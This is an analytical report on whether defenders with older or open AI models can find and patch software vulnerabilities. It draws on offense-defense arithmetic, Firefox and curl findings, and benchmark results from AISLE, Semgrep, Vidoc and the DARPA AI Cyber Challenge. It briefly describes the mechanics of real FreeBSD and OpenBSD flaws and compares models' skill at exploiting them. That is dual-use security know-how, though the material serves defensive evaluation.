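AI makes searching cheaper for attackers as well as defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, studied what happens when both sides increase their effort together. In their model, one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, until none are left. If the attacker spends *A* and the defender *D*, the expected number of flaws that the attacker knows and the defender does not is

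min(*N*, *A*) · (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

As long as neither side has found everything, this is the independent case again, with *a* = *A*/*N* and *d* = *D*/*N*. When both sides search little, they mostly find different flaws, so the attacker gains by searching more. As both search more, the defender eventually finds most of the flaws and the attacker has few chances left. Garfinkel and Dafoe conclude that growing investment helps attackers first and defenders later.

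They mostly examine sides that invest equally, but their formula also works for a defender who is behind. The table shows the formula's results for a program with 400 flaws.

| Attacker's effort | Zero-days if the defender matches it | Zero-days if the defender manages half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75 | 88 |
| 200 | 100 | 150 |
| 300 | 75 | 188 |
| 400 | 0 | 200 |
| 800 | 0 | 0 |

If the defender keeps up with the attacker, the attacker has the most zero-days, 100, when each side can find half the flaws. If the defender manages only half as much as the attacker, the peak rises to 200 and comes when the attacker puts in twice as much effort as in the first case. So a defender with a trailing model can still benefit from easier searching eventually, but it must first get through a longer and more dangerous period.

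The model makes three simplifying assumptions: the flaws one side finds are unrelated to those the other finds, nobody adds new flaws during the search, and each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last. Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the basic pattern still holds when the two sides' finds are related or returns diminish. If both sides tend to find the same flaws, the defender benefits, because more of its work removes flaws the attacker would have used. They thought automated tools might overlap in what they find more than human experts do, which would help defenders who use AI.

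The formula's assumption about effort is a bigger problem for a trailing defender. It assumes that enough effort always finds the last flaw, so a weak model only needs more time. If a model can't find some flaws however long it runs, the defender's results eventually stop improving and the remaining flaws stay open to the attacker. The formula also treats a flaw as closed once the defender finds it, although it can stay open on users' machines for months if they are slow to install the fix.

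### Whether the flaws run out

Mozilla is more optimistic. *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to have an advantage because human experts could find flaws that automated tools could not. An attacker could pay experts to spend months on a single flaw, while a defender could not afford to search everything that way. According to the paper, Mythos Preview removes this advantage because Mozilla has found no kind of flaw that people can find and the model can't. Mozilla has also seen no flaw in the model's results that an elite human researcher could not have found. Because people designed Firefox in modules they can understand, Mozilla does not expect an endless supply of stranger flaws. It concludes that the defects "are finite" and that defenders can now find them all.

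The argument depends on the defender having a model about as good as the attacker's, as Mozilla did. An agency with a trailing model still faces a gap. The old gap was between what people could find and what tools could find, and the new one is between what the frontier model can find and what the agency's own model can find. An attacker can exploit the new gap in the same way.

In May 2026, after the 423 fixes, Mozilla's engineers wrote that there were still more flaws to find. In August, the notice for Firefox 154 from Mozilla (2026) included several high-severity flaws, at least two of them reported by a researcher at OpenAI. In November, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown flaws in Firefox, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). Those may be old flaws that Mythos Preview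 missed or new ones that Mozilla's programmers had introduced since April. The first explanation would mean that different models find fewer of the same flaws than a defender would like, and the second that new flaws keep appearing as old ones are fixed.

It is hard to tell from release totals whether the number of fixes is falling. TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) counts 167 security fixes in one October release, fewer than in Firefox 150, but Mozilla began releasing new versions more often in September, so each one covers less time. *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026) explains that Mozilla now publishes a separate notice for each memory flaw it finds itself, instead of grouping them, so outsiders can infer very little from a rise in the number of notices since the spring.

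Many of the bugs were probably in new code. Of the 316 bugs in the three collective entries for Firefox 150, Mozilla lists 154 as affecting only the current version, 107 as also affecting a long-support version from mid-2025, and 55 as affecting an even older version as well. If those lists show where the flaws existed, about half came from code less than a year old. The true share would be smaller if Mozilla left some minor flaws unfixed in the older versions and didn't list them there, which is possible.

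A small calculation shows how a steady supply of new flaws affects the finite-flaws claim. Suppose programmers add 20 flaws a month, and each month the defender's model finds the same share of all the flaws present. If a weaker model finds 20 percent, the number left after each search settles at 80. If a stronger one finds 60 percent, it settles at about 13. Neither model gets the number to zero, but even the weaker one keeps it from growing indefinitely. However, any kind of flaw that the model always misses will accumulate with each release until someone searches with a better model.

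Mozilla acknowledges a version of this problem in a footnote. If AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their flaws could grow more complex at least as fast as models get better at finding them. Mozilla therefore wants critical software to stay understandable to people. It also plans to scan each change as it enters the code, before users receive it. That would be a good use of a trailing model in any organisation that writes software, because attackers can't exploit a flaw in users' software if it is fixed before release.

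### Fixes that reach countries without the model

Most Firefox users have never had access to Mythos Preview, but they still benefited from the 271 fixes. Firefox updates automatically, so a hospital in a country that could not buy the model got the same repairs as an American bank. The security of software that many countries share depends on the best model that any friendly searcher has applied to it, and hardly at all on the agency's own model.

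In the earlier illustration, an agency that searched alone and found 20 percent of the flaws would leave between 200 and 224 for the attacker. If the program's maker searches with a model as good as the attacker's, between 0 and 84 remain, even if the agency does no searching itself.

This spillover depends on decisions the agency does not control. Someone with a strong model has to pick the program and report its flaws instead of keeping them secret, and the program's maker needs enough people to fix them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort. Anthropic picked Firefox partly because hundreds of millions of people use it, and it may take much longer for someone to pick a less popular program. The agency also has to install the update promptly because the changed code is public, even though Mozilla keeps its detailed bug reports private until most users have updated.

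A second example comes from cryptography, where a flaw can be repaired before anyone is exposed to it. HAWK was a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove that a message or software update comes from its sender. It was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for an American standard. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly advised on organising the project.

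HAWK hides a regular grid of points in a space with many dimensions, and an attacker has to recover the hidden structure. Mathematicians already knew that a certain kind of symmetry in the grid would make this easier, but they didn't know whether an attacker could find one in HAWK's grid, and the model did. For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to break, but they would need keys twice as long to be as safe as their designers intended, which would make HAWK much less appealing.

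Anthropic told the designers in June and published the attack on 28 July. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK the next day (The Hacker News, 2026). No working system used the scheme, so nobody had to install a fix. Any country that would have adopted the standard has avoided the weakness, whatever AI models it owns.

A frontier model may not have been needed to find the weakness in HAWK. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, says that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that a person reached similar results later the same week. A colleague who had worked on one of those attempts thought only one modest step had been missing. This is slight evidence that capable searchers tend to find the same weaknesses, which favours defenders in the arithmetic above. It also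 suggests that a hostile laboratory that found the flaw first could not have counted on keeping it secret for long.

### Software that nobody else will search

The agency gets no such help with software that only it uses. A company with a frontier model is unlikely to examine the program that one hospital wrote to manage its appointments, or the code that connects a power grid's control room to its substations. For these programs, *d* depends entirely on the agency's own model, scaffold and staff. If software has been abandoned, someone may find its flaws, but no maker is left to issue a patch, so the agency has to repair the program, replace it or cut it off from the network.

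A trailing model can therefore add most in these programs. Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox, which experts had tested for two decades. Few people have looked for flaws in a hospital's own software, so many of the easy ones are probably still there. Even cheap models can do well at finding flaws when given a small, isolated piece of code. An attacker's model would find the easy flaws too, which is a reason for defenders to start soon.

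But the agency can't simply copy Mozilla's method. Mozilla's engineers found that the process around the model had to fit their own code and tools. They could also rely on crashes to confirm most flaws, because much of Firefox is written in C++, where memory errors are common. A serious flaw in an appointment system might instead let one patient open another's record without causing a crash. Someone who knows the system would have to write a test for that, such as one that logs in as the first patient, requests the second patient's record and raises an alarm if it appears.

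## Small open models tested on bugs a frontier model had found

The agency has only its own model to search software that nobody else will search. In April 2026 the security company AISLE tested how well small models, most of them open-weight, could analyze flaws that Mythos Preview had found. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, concluded that success depends more on the system around a model than on the model itself, and that defenders could start with the models they already had.

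AISLE sells such a system. Its product Snapshot runs inside a customer's own network, and The Next Web's *Avast's former CEO built an AI that found every OpenSSL zero-day* describes banks and defence contractors as the intended buyers. AISLE profits if customers believe they can do without Mythos Preview, while Anthropic has the opposite interest, and its warnings about the model's dangers also advertise it. Checks by outsiders are better evidence than either company's own account.

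### One function at a time

AISLE cut out the single function that contained each flaw, added some explanation, and asked the models for a security assessment in one request. The models did not have to search an operating system, and they could not run code or open other files. Six of the eight models came out in 2025, so they are about as old as the agency's model.

One flaw had been in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, for 17 years and could give an outsider full control of a file server. The flawed function copies up to 400 bytes of login data from the network into a space with room for 96, without checking that the data fits. AISLE told the models that the data and its stated length came from the network. All eight found the flaw. The smallest, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b, also worked out how much room was left and rated the flaw critical.

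The other flaw, 27 years old, was in the part of OpenBSD that keeps track of which pieces of a transmission have arrived. The code checks the end of a reported range but not its start. Position numbers wrap around to zero after they reach their maximum, so an attacker can choose a start far enough away to pass two checks that no valid number could pass together. The system then follows a pointer to nothing and crashes. Although AISLE's prompts often included hints, such as advice to consider wraparound, only GPT-OSS-120b's answer contained the whole chain of steps leading to the crash, along with essentially the fix that OpenBSD had adopted. Kimi K2's answer contained part of the chain. Qwen3 32B's answer described the OpenBSD code as robust, although its assessment of the FreeBSD flaw had been perfect.

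AISLE also gave more than 25 models a short Java program that looks vulnerable but isn't. The program appears to put a user's input into a database command, which would let an outsider rewrite the command, but it actually stores the input in a list and then uses a different entry. GPT-OSS-20b and DeepSeek R1 identified this correctly, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.5 and all three versions of GPT-4.1 wrongly reported a vulnerability.

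One short program is weak evidence for Fort's reading that small models can do better than large ones. GPT-OSS-120b, the only model to solve the OpenBSD problem, failed this easy test, and so did two other small open models, while the larger Claude Opus 4.6 passed. The results support Fort's more modest point that a model's rank on one security task does little to predict its rank on the next, so the agency can't pick a model from a general ranking and expect it to be good at searching hospital software.

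### The same function after the fix

On 9 April AISLE added a test that changes how to interpret the FreeBSD result. A reader, Chase Brower, had found that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when given the repaired function. AISLE then gave six models both the vulnerable and repaired versions, three times each.

| Model | Reported a flaw before the fix | Reported a flaw after the fix |
|---|---|---|
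| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The models raised a false alarm in 12 of the 18 runs on repaired code. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 called the function vulnerable whether or not the flaw was there, so their verdicts were no help in telling whether it was safe.

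Most of the false alarms rested on the same mistaken argument, that the length could be negative and slip past the new check. FreeBSD stores the length as an unsigned integer, which can't be negative. Because the mistake was systematic, asking one of these models three times and taking the majority answer would not have helped.

A newly patched function is unusually hard to judge because it closely resembles a vulnerable one, and AISLE's prompt encouraged the models to look for flaws. False alarms are probably rarer on ordinary code, but they have to be far rarer for a scan to be useful.

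### How false alarms swamp a search

Suppose a program has 100,000 functions, 100 of them flawed, and the model finds every flaw. It also raises a false alarm on some share *f* of the 99,900 harmless functions. The share of its reports that are true is then

100 / (100 + 99,900 · *f*).

The last column of the table assumes that a person needs half an hour to check each report.

| False-alarm rate | False reports | Share of reports that are true | Hours of checking |
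|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49,950 | 0.2% | 25,025 |
| 10% | 9,990 | 1.0% | 5,045 |
| 1% | 999 | 9.1% | 550 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 50% | 100 |

Harmless functions outnumber flawed ones by about a thousand to one, so the usefulness of the model's reports depends almost entirely on how often it flags harmless code. At a 50 percent false-alarm rate, one reviewer would need about 15 years to get through the list of flagged functions. Even at a rate of 1 percent, ten of every eleven reports are wrong.

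Tests on whole projects show the same difficulty. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) found that a high share of reports from detectors built on language models were false. Conventional scanners often raised far more warnings, and most of those were false too. Small models from 2024 do especially badly. *Can Open-Source LLM Agents Replace Static Application Security Testing Tools?* (2026) ran three local models, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, over 224 files and reported "disastrously low accuracy". If an agency has only a small model of that age, a plain scan of its code is unlikely to be worth reviewers' time.

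### Searching without hints

The most common objection to AISLE's tests is that pointing a model at the right function removes the hard part. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how commentators such as Gary Marcus and Cal Newport cited the tests as evidence against Anthropic, although AISLE had told the models where to look and what kind of bug to find. Fort had conceded much of this in his list of caveats, where he calls the results an upper bound on how the models would do in a fully autonomous search. He argues that a good scaffold also cuts a program into small pieces before the model sees it. That is true, but the scaffold would also pass the model all the harmless pieces, and several of these models could not tell a harmless piece from a flawed one.

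In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested three leading closed models of the time and two models it counts as open-source, this time without the hints. It gave each model the whole file and simply asked it to find the vulnerability, eight times each. On the FreeBSD file, only GPT-5.4 named the right function as its main finding, in two of eight runs. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw every time, while Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function in all eight runs but made it the main finding only once.

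Results improved sharply when Semgrep supplied only the flawed function. All three closed models then recognised the FreeBSD flaw in every run, and Opus 4.6 described most or all of the OpenBSD flaw in every run. DeepSeek R1 did worst on the FreeBSD flaw in Semgrep's test, though Fort had called it perhaps the most precise model on that flaw. In at least one OpenBSD run, it described the problem correctly but then concluded that the code was safe.

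So the objection holds for a plain prompt, but it applies to the best public models of April 2026 as much as to the older ones. The models in Semgrep's test also had neither the scaffold nor the thousand attempts that Mythos Preview had on OpenBSD.

*We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, from another security company, Vidoc Security, shows how much a better procedure adds. Vidoc ran GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 inside an open-source coding agent. The model first planned how to divide a file, then a separate copy examined each piece and could open other files to check a suspected flaw. The model split the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces, and the flaw was in the thirtieth.

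Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the FreeBSD flaw in all three attempts. Both also found a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, that made it trust forged certificates. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw all three times, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully reproduced the flaws in FFmpeg or wolfSSL, another cryptography library. In the best wolfSSL attempt, the model found the right part of the code and noticed that a check was missing, but it misidentified the check and therefore what an attacker could do.

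Opus 4.6 thus went from no successes in eight attempts on the OpenBSD file to three in three. The two companies scored answers differently, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. Vidoc also chose the file in advance, which is a large hint, and gives no count of false reports from the other pieces. It sells a product for checking and ranking such reports, so it benefits from its conclusion that this is now the hard part. The two models were new in April, but an agency could now host something similar, since GLM-5.2 roughly matches Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks.

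### AISLE's scan of a whole operating system

AISLE answered the objection with a deliberately simple scanner, nano-analyzer, which Fort describes in *System Over Model*. A cheap model writes a short briefing on what each file does and where outside data enters it. The scanner then prompts a model to look for flaws using the briefing. Over several rounds of review, the scanner tries to reject each finding and can search the rest of the program for evidence. It never runs any code.

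GPT-OSS-120b found the flaw in all three runs on the full 1,653-line FreeBSD file, and GPT-OSS-20b found it in two of the three. Neither model reported the flaw in the repaired file, although GPT-OSS-20b had raised a false alarm on the repaired function every time in the earlier test. The review rounds appear to have removed that error. The benchmark only counted reports of this flaw, so it did not measure the false-alarm rate for the rest of the file.

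AISLE then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, with GPT-5.4-nano, OpenAI's smallest closed model at the time. The scan covered about 35,000 files and took ten hours. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Staff sorted them by the scanner's confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 using coding assistants, and several were real. The maintainer of FreeBSD's file-sharing code confirmed one bug, and the security team began investigating another that had been in the networking code for about 26 years. All the scans and experiments cost less than $100 in total.

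This is better evidence than the tests on isolated functions, because nobody told the model where to look. It also shows a practical way to handle false alarms, which is to rank the findings and read only as many as the staff can manage. Real flaws further down the list then stay in the program. The simple scanner reliably found only a handful of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE's full system had discovered in 2025. Some of the 15 were missed by every model.

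### The count in curl

AISLE's best-known result comes from curl, a data-transfer tool with an estimated 30 billion installations. In June 2026, Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reported that AISLE had discovered six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in curl, while Mythos Preview had discovered one.

Curl's own records support this. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *[Daniel's week] June 26, 2026*, credits AISLE with six of the 18 reports. The advisories reproduced in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN678* (2026) include one flaw reported by a researcher "powered by Mythos". Stenberg's release notes rate four of the 18 flaws as medium and 14 as low. By those ratings, AISLE found one medium flaw and five low ones, and the Mythos flaw was low.

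The Mythos finding came from a single scan that someone with access to the model ran for curl. The report, dated 6 May, covered 178,000 lines of code and listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already describes, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. In *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), Stenberg concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", but stressed that AI tools in general find far more than older code analysers.

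The six-to-one count compares searches made under unequal conditions. AI tools, including AISLE's, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in curl in the eight to ten months before Mythos Preview searched it, so the easy bugs were already gone. AISLE (2026) had been searching curl since autumn 2025 and returned to it after Stenberg published his verdict on Mythos. The amount of computing and staff time it used is unknown. Its researcher Joshua Rogers submitted the reports, so the system also included an expert.

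Despite these objections, the result still shows that other searchers can find flaws that a frontier model missed in a single scan. At least ten of the flaws in the June release were reported to curl after 6 May, and all of them were already in the code when Mythos Preview scanned it. Other searchers found them within weeks. This fits the independent case in the earlier arithmetic, where each side finds flaws that the other misses. So the agency can still find new flaws with its own model after someone has searched the same program with a better one.

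The six flaws don't show that an old open model is enough. Fort told Axios that AISLE combines proprietary models with open-source ones that it has trained further on its own security expertise, and the company's account does not identify which model found each flaw. Fort's *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* adds that AISLE and Anthropic were each credited with three flaws in FreeBSD, and that AISLE was credited with five and Anthropic with one in an April release of OpenSSL. He claims parity only in finding flaws, not in exploiting them. These counts depend heavily on where each company chose to look, and they leave out flaws that are not yet public.

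Newer evidence from curl is more about judging bugs than finding them. In November, Anthropic's scanning service for open-source projects sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team accepted five. Another 36 were real bugs without security significance, three were not bugs, and one came with a patch that would have created the flaw it warned about. The service was therefore right about a real problem in 41 of 45 cases, but it badly overrated the danger. Curl had recently raised its threshold for calling something a vulnerability, which partly explains why the team accepted so few. Maintainers who have to fix the problems still appear harder to convince than reviewers paid by Anthropic, who had earlier agreed exactly with Mythos Preview's severity rating in 89 percent of 198 reports, according to Carlini and colleagues.

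Accurate reports can also overwhelm the people who receive them. By late May curl was getting more than one security report a day, and Stenberg's wife had begun to worry about his hours. Since 26 October the project has handled all but the most serious reports in public, hoping to share the work. A hospital with two or three programmers would be overwhelmed much sooner.

### What can make up for a weaker model

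A good scaffold helps weaker models most. Using a working program whose flaws were not public, Galea Curmi and Wilde (2026), in *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?*, compared a minimal prompt with a detailed one that included a map of which functions call which and where outside data enters. The detailed prompt raised the severity-weighted yield of security findings by 86 percent for the small open model Gemma 4 31B, 36 percent for GLM-5.1, and only 2 percent for GPT-5.5, a frontier model at the time. Ordinary software can produce such maps automatically, so the agency doesn't need a better model to get one.

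Running different models also helps. Across the 24 configurations that Galea Curmi and Wilde tested, reviewers confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. No configuration found more than 60.4 percent of them in two runs, and 14.3 percent were found by only one model. The agency would probably do better to run three or four cheap models than to run its preferred model many more times.

Running the same model more times helps when its failures are partly luck. If one run finds a flaw with probability *p*, then *n* independent runs find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. Qwen 3.6-plus put the right OpenBSD function first in one run of eight. At that rate, at least one of 20 runs would do so about 93 percent of the time. But the other runs would put different, mostly wrong suspicions first, and someone would have to recognise the right one. If the model can't follow the reasoning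 at all, *p* is zero and extra runs add only false alarms.

The agency also has its own source code and staff who know how its systems should behave, which helps with flaws that let one patient open another's record. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on this kind of flaw, using four programs with 144 known cases. A Mythos model in Anthropic's own scanner found 13.9 percent of them. The open-weight GLM-5.2 found 16.0 percent and Kimi K3 24.4 percent, with a similar share of correct reports. The best closed model without a special scaffold, Claude Opus 5, found 38.2 percent.

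Semgrep scored Mythos by a different method and could only run it in a scanner that looks for many kinds of flaw at once, so the ranking is unreliable. Changing the scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol alone altered the share of flaws it found 6.5-fold, more than any difference between models. Semgrep sells a scaffold, but *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026), an academic test not tied to a product, also found a narrow gap on web flaws. The open-weight MiniMax model detected about as many as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's Codex, though Claude did better than all three.

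Proving that a flaw is real seems to depend more on the model itself. *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (2026) tested whether twelve setups with local models could build an input that triggers a known flaw. Almost every run identified the right function and the missing check, but many failed to construct the exact input. No model with fewer than 27 billion parameters solved any of the harder tasks. It would therefore be hard for a scaffold around such a model to discard false alarms in the way Mozilla's scaffold did.

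In Anthropic's own tests, the frontier model Mythos Preview found roughly twice as many flaws as Opus 4.6 when both had the same scaffold and number of attempts. Carlini and colleagues ran both models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source projects. Opus 4.6 caused about 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, compared with 595 for Mythos Preview. At the most severe level, where an attacker controls what the program does next, Opus 4.6 had no crashes and Mythos Preview had ten.

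The small models AISLE tested were also weak at exploitation. When asked whether an attacker could use the FreeBSD flaw, they reasoned competently about the system's protections, but none found the method Mythos Preview used to get around the main obstacle. AISLE never tested the alternatives the models proposed. As with Opus 4.6 and Firefox, the agency could still fix such flaws without being able to exploit them.

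## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge: patching with models from 2025

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025, provides the clearest record of how well 2025 models could repair software flaws. It was organised by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The seven finalist teams built systems that had to find and fix flaws in real open-source software. According to Trail of Bits (2025), the security company that came second, the rules prohibited human interaction. The systems used models that are now more than a year old, about the same age as the defending agency's model.

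### What the finalists did

The organisers wrote most of the 63 flaws themselves, taking ideas from historical ones, and planted them in C and Java programs such as curl, Wireshark and PDFBox. They wanted new flaws because a model may have been trained on the published fix for an old one. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found that about a quarter of the patches AI agents wrote for publicly known flaws were nearly the same as the developers' own.

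*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final. The contest ran for about 143 hours, and each team could spend up to $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. Some tasks covered a whole program and others only a recent change to it. A correct patch earned up to six points, while an input that triggered a flaw earned up to two. Late submissions earned less. The penalty for mistakes was small, and a system that was right half the time lost only 6 percent of its score on a task. Theori, which placed third, got only 32 percent of its patches right. A hospital could not accept that rate, so the ranking is a poor guide to which system the agency should install.

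Most teams used commercial models, and about 94 percent of the money spent on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI. Trail of Bits avoided the expensive reasoning models and broke the work into small steps that a mid-range model could handle. Only one team used an open model it had trained further, a version of Meta's Llama that looked up relevant code. The contest therefore shows what older models can do but provides very little evidence about models that run on a defender's own servers.

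The finalists found 54 of 70 planted flaws (77 percent) and patched 43 (61 percent), according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*. The first key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) gives the same percentages. DARPA has since corrected the number of planted flaws to 63, and an editor's note in its *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the revised shares as 86 percent found and 68 percent patched.

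Both sets of figures cover all seven finalists together, counting a flaw if any of their systems found or patched it. The winner, Team Atlanta's Atlantis, proved that 43 flaws existed and correctly patched about 31, based on the accuracy rates in Zhang and colleagues. Some of those may have been real flaws that nobody planted. An agency that ran only the best system would have patched roughly half of the planted flaws.

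Better engineering would have raised that share without a better model. Wireshark's compiled files needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably crashed two of the leading systems. Another team lost most of its patch points because of a bug in its submission code. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only basic techniques would have finished in the top three if it had run reliably.

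The finalists also found real flaws that the organisers had not planted. DARPA initially counted 18, with patches for 11. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with patches for 12.

DARPA puts the average cost at $152 per task and the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes. The $152 average covers every kind of successful submission, including verdicts on whether somebody else's bug report was valid. Dividing the teams' total spending of $359,000 by the roughly 99 correct patches they produced, many of them for the same flaws, gives around $3,600 per patch, including the cost of finding the flaw.

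### How a system makes a patch

All seven systems repeated roughly the same steps, which *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (Xu, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail. The system first runs an isolated copy of the program on an input that triggers the flaw. A tool called a sanitizer stops the program when it detects a memory error and reports where the error happened. The system then collects the surrounding code and asks the model for a corrected version. It rebuilds the program with the patch and runs the same input and the project's own tests. If anything fails, the next request to the model includes the failed patch and the error messages.

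| Step | What a machine can check | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce the fault | The program crashes on the input | Some flaws cause a crash only on a second run |
| Propose a change | Whether the change fits the existing code | It may treat a symptom and leave the cause |
| Rebuild | The program compiles | Code that compiles can still do the wrong thing |
| Rerun the input | The crash is gone | Other inputs may still trigger the flaw |
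| Run the tests | Everything the tests cover still works | The tests may not cover the changed behaviour |

Small gaps in the information given to a model can ruin a patch. In one trial on the web server nginx, Team Atlanta's basic patching agent wrote code that compiled in 5 of 20 attempts. When the team added two missing type definitions to the request, 18 of 20 attempts compiled. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) similarly reports that giving an agent instructions for building and testing each program raised the share of crashes it stopped in C and C++ programs from 72 to 92 percent. The agency can supply this kind of information whatever model it has.

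A weaker model benefits from this loop because the computer rejects most bad patches automatically. The model can fail nine times and succeed on the tenth without taking up anyone's time, whereas in flaw-finding somebody has to read each false positive.

Retrying has a limit, though. Suppose each attempt has a probability *c* of being correct and a probability *w* of being wrong but passing every check. If the system keeps trying until something passes, the probability that the accepted patch is correct is

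*c* / (*c* + *w*),

however many attempts it takes. So retries give the agency patches for more flaws, but they don't make any one patch more trustworthy. Error messages may improve later attempts, but only by pointing out mistakes that the checks can detect. When Shen and colleagues raised the spending limit from $5 to $25 per flaw, the best agent's share of properly fixed flaws rose only from 59.2 to 61.5 percent.

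### What the checks miss

Zhang and colleagues measured how often wrong patches pass automatic checks. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model, the 63 planted flaws and the inputs that triggered them. Working in Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding tool, the model produced patches that passed all the checks for 53 of the flaws. Experts judged 20 of those 53 patches wrong. Running the model cost about $120, and checking its patches took one person a week. The more accurate contest systems had a lower error rate, with 16 to 21 percent of their patches wrong.

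Team Atlanta later sorted 145 such patches by their mistakes, and some had more than one. The most common mistake, found in 55 patches, was to remove the flaw but change what the program normally does. In 38, the patch suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, and in 28 it added a safeguard that was too weak. In one Wireshark flaw, the program relied on the length stated in a packet, which an attacker can falsify, and many of the patches still relied on it.

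Le and colleagues describe a flaw in PHP, a language for building websites, that shows how a bad patch can look fine. A PHP function that lists the numbers between two limits crashed when one limit was itself a list. The developers fixed the faulty check that caused the crash. A more defensive patch, which rejects any pair of limits that mixes numbers and text, also stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests. But it breaks websites that rely on mixed limits, which PHP is supposed to accept. In a hospital, a patch like this might reject valid patient records.

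To catch such mistakes, Shen and colleagues tested each patch with more crashing inputs and with harmless ones, and compared the results with those of a correct fix. On average across eleven AI agents, 83 percent of patches stopped the original crash, but only 45 percent passed every test.

Attackers will also look for ways around a fix. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which AI agents attacked software that other agents were repairing. In 92 of the 524 tests where a defender had stopped the first exploit (18 percent), a different exploit worked. That rate is only a rough guide, because some of the repairs were unfinished and the tests were not independent of each other.

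Better checks on patches can close much of the gap between an older model and a newer one. Of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 53 accepted patches, 33 (62 percent) were correct. An extra check that rejected half of the wrong patches and none of the correct ones would have raised that share to 77 percent (33 of 43). The best models of early 2026 reached about 80 percent without the extra check.

The agency could build such a check from its own records by running last month's appointments through the old and patched programs and having staff look at every difference. Some differences would be intentional, because a correct fix sometimes changes what a program does. The agency could also fuzz the patched program for a few minutes. One contest team, Shellphish, did that, and all 11 of its patches were correct, although its strict filter also meant it submitted few.

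### Older and newer models on the same flaws

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a rerun on the contest's 63 flaws. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had correctly fixed 33 of them. In the rerun, combinations of models and coding tools from February 2026 fixed about 36 to 45. The coding tools had also improved, so the newer models don't account for the whole gain. However, the older model's total combined three runs, while each newer combination had only one, which favors the older model in the comparison.

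Other tests isolate the model's effect by keeping the scaffold the same. Shen and colleagues used 213 flaws, which they moved into newer versions of the programs and disguised so a memorised fix would not work. Le and colleagues used 112 historical flaws and added tests the developers had written for their own fixes.

| Source | Model | Stopped the original crash | Passed the stricter tests |
|---|---|---|---|
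| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5 | 96% | 42% |
| Shen and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 58% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 38% |
| Shen and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 93% | 48% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 78% | 44% |
| Le and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61% |

By the stricter tests, each older model fixed 72 to 79 percent as many flaws as the newer one. In Team Atlanta's rerun, the figure was 73 percent. GPT-5 is eleven months older than GPT-5.6 Sol, so a lag of about a year seems to reduce a defender's correct patches by roughly a quarter. This loss is much smaller than the gap in writing exploits.

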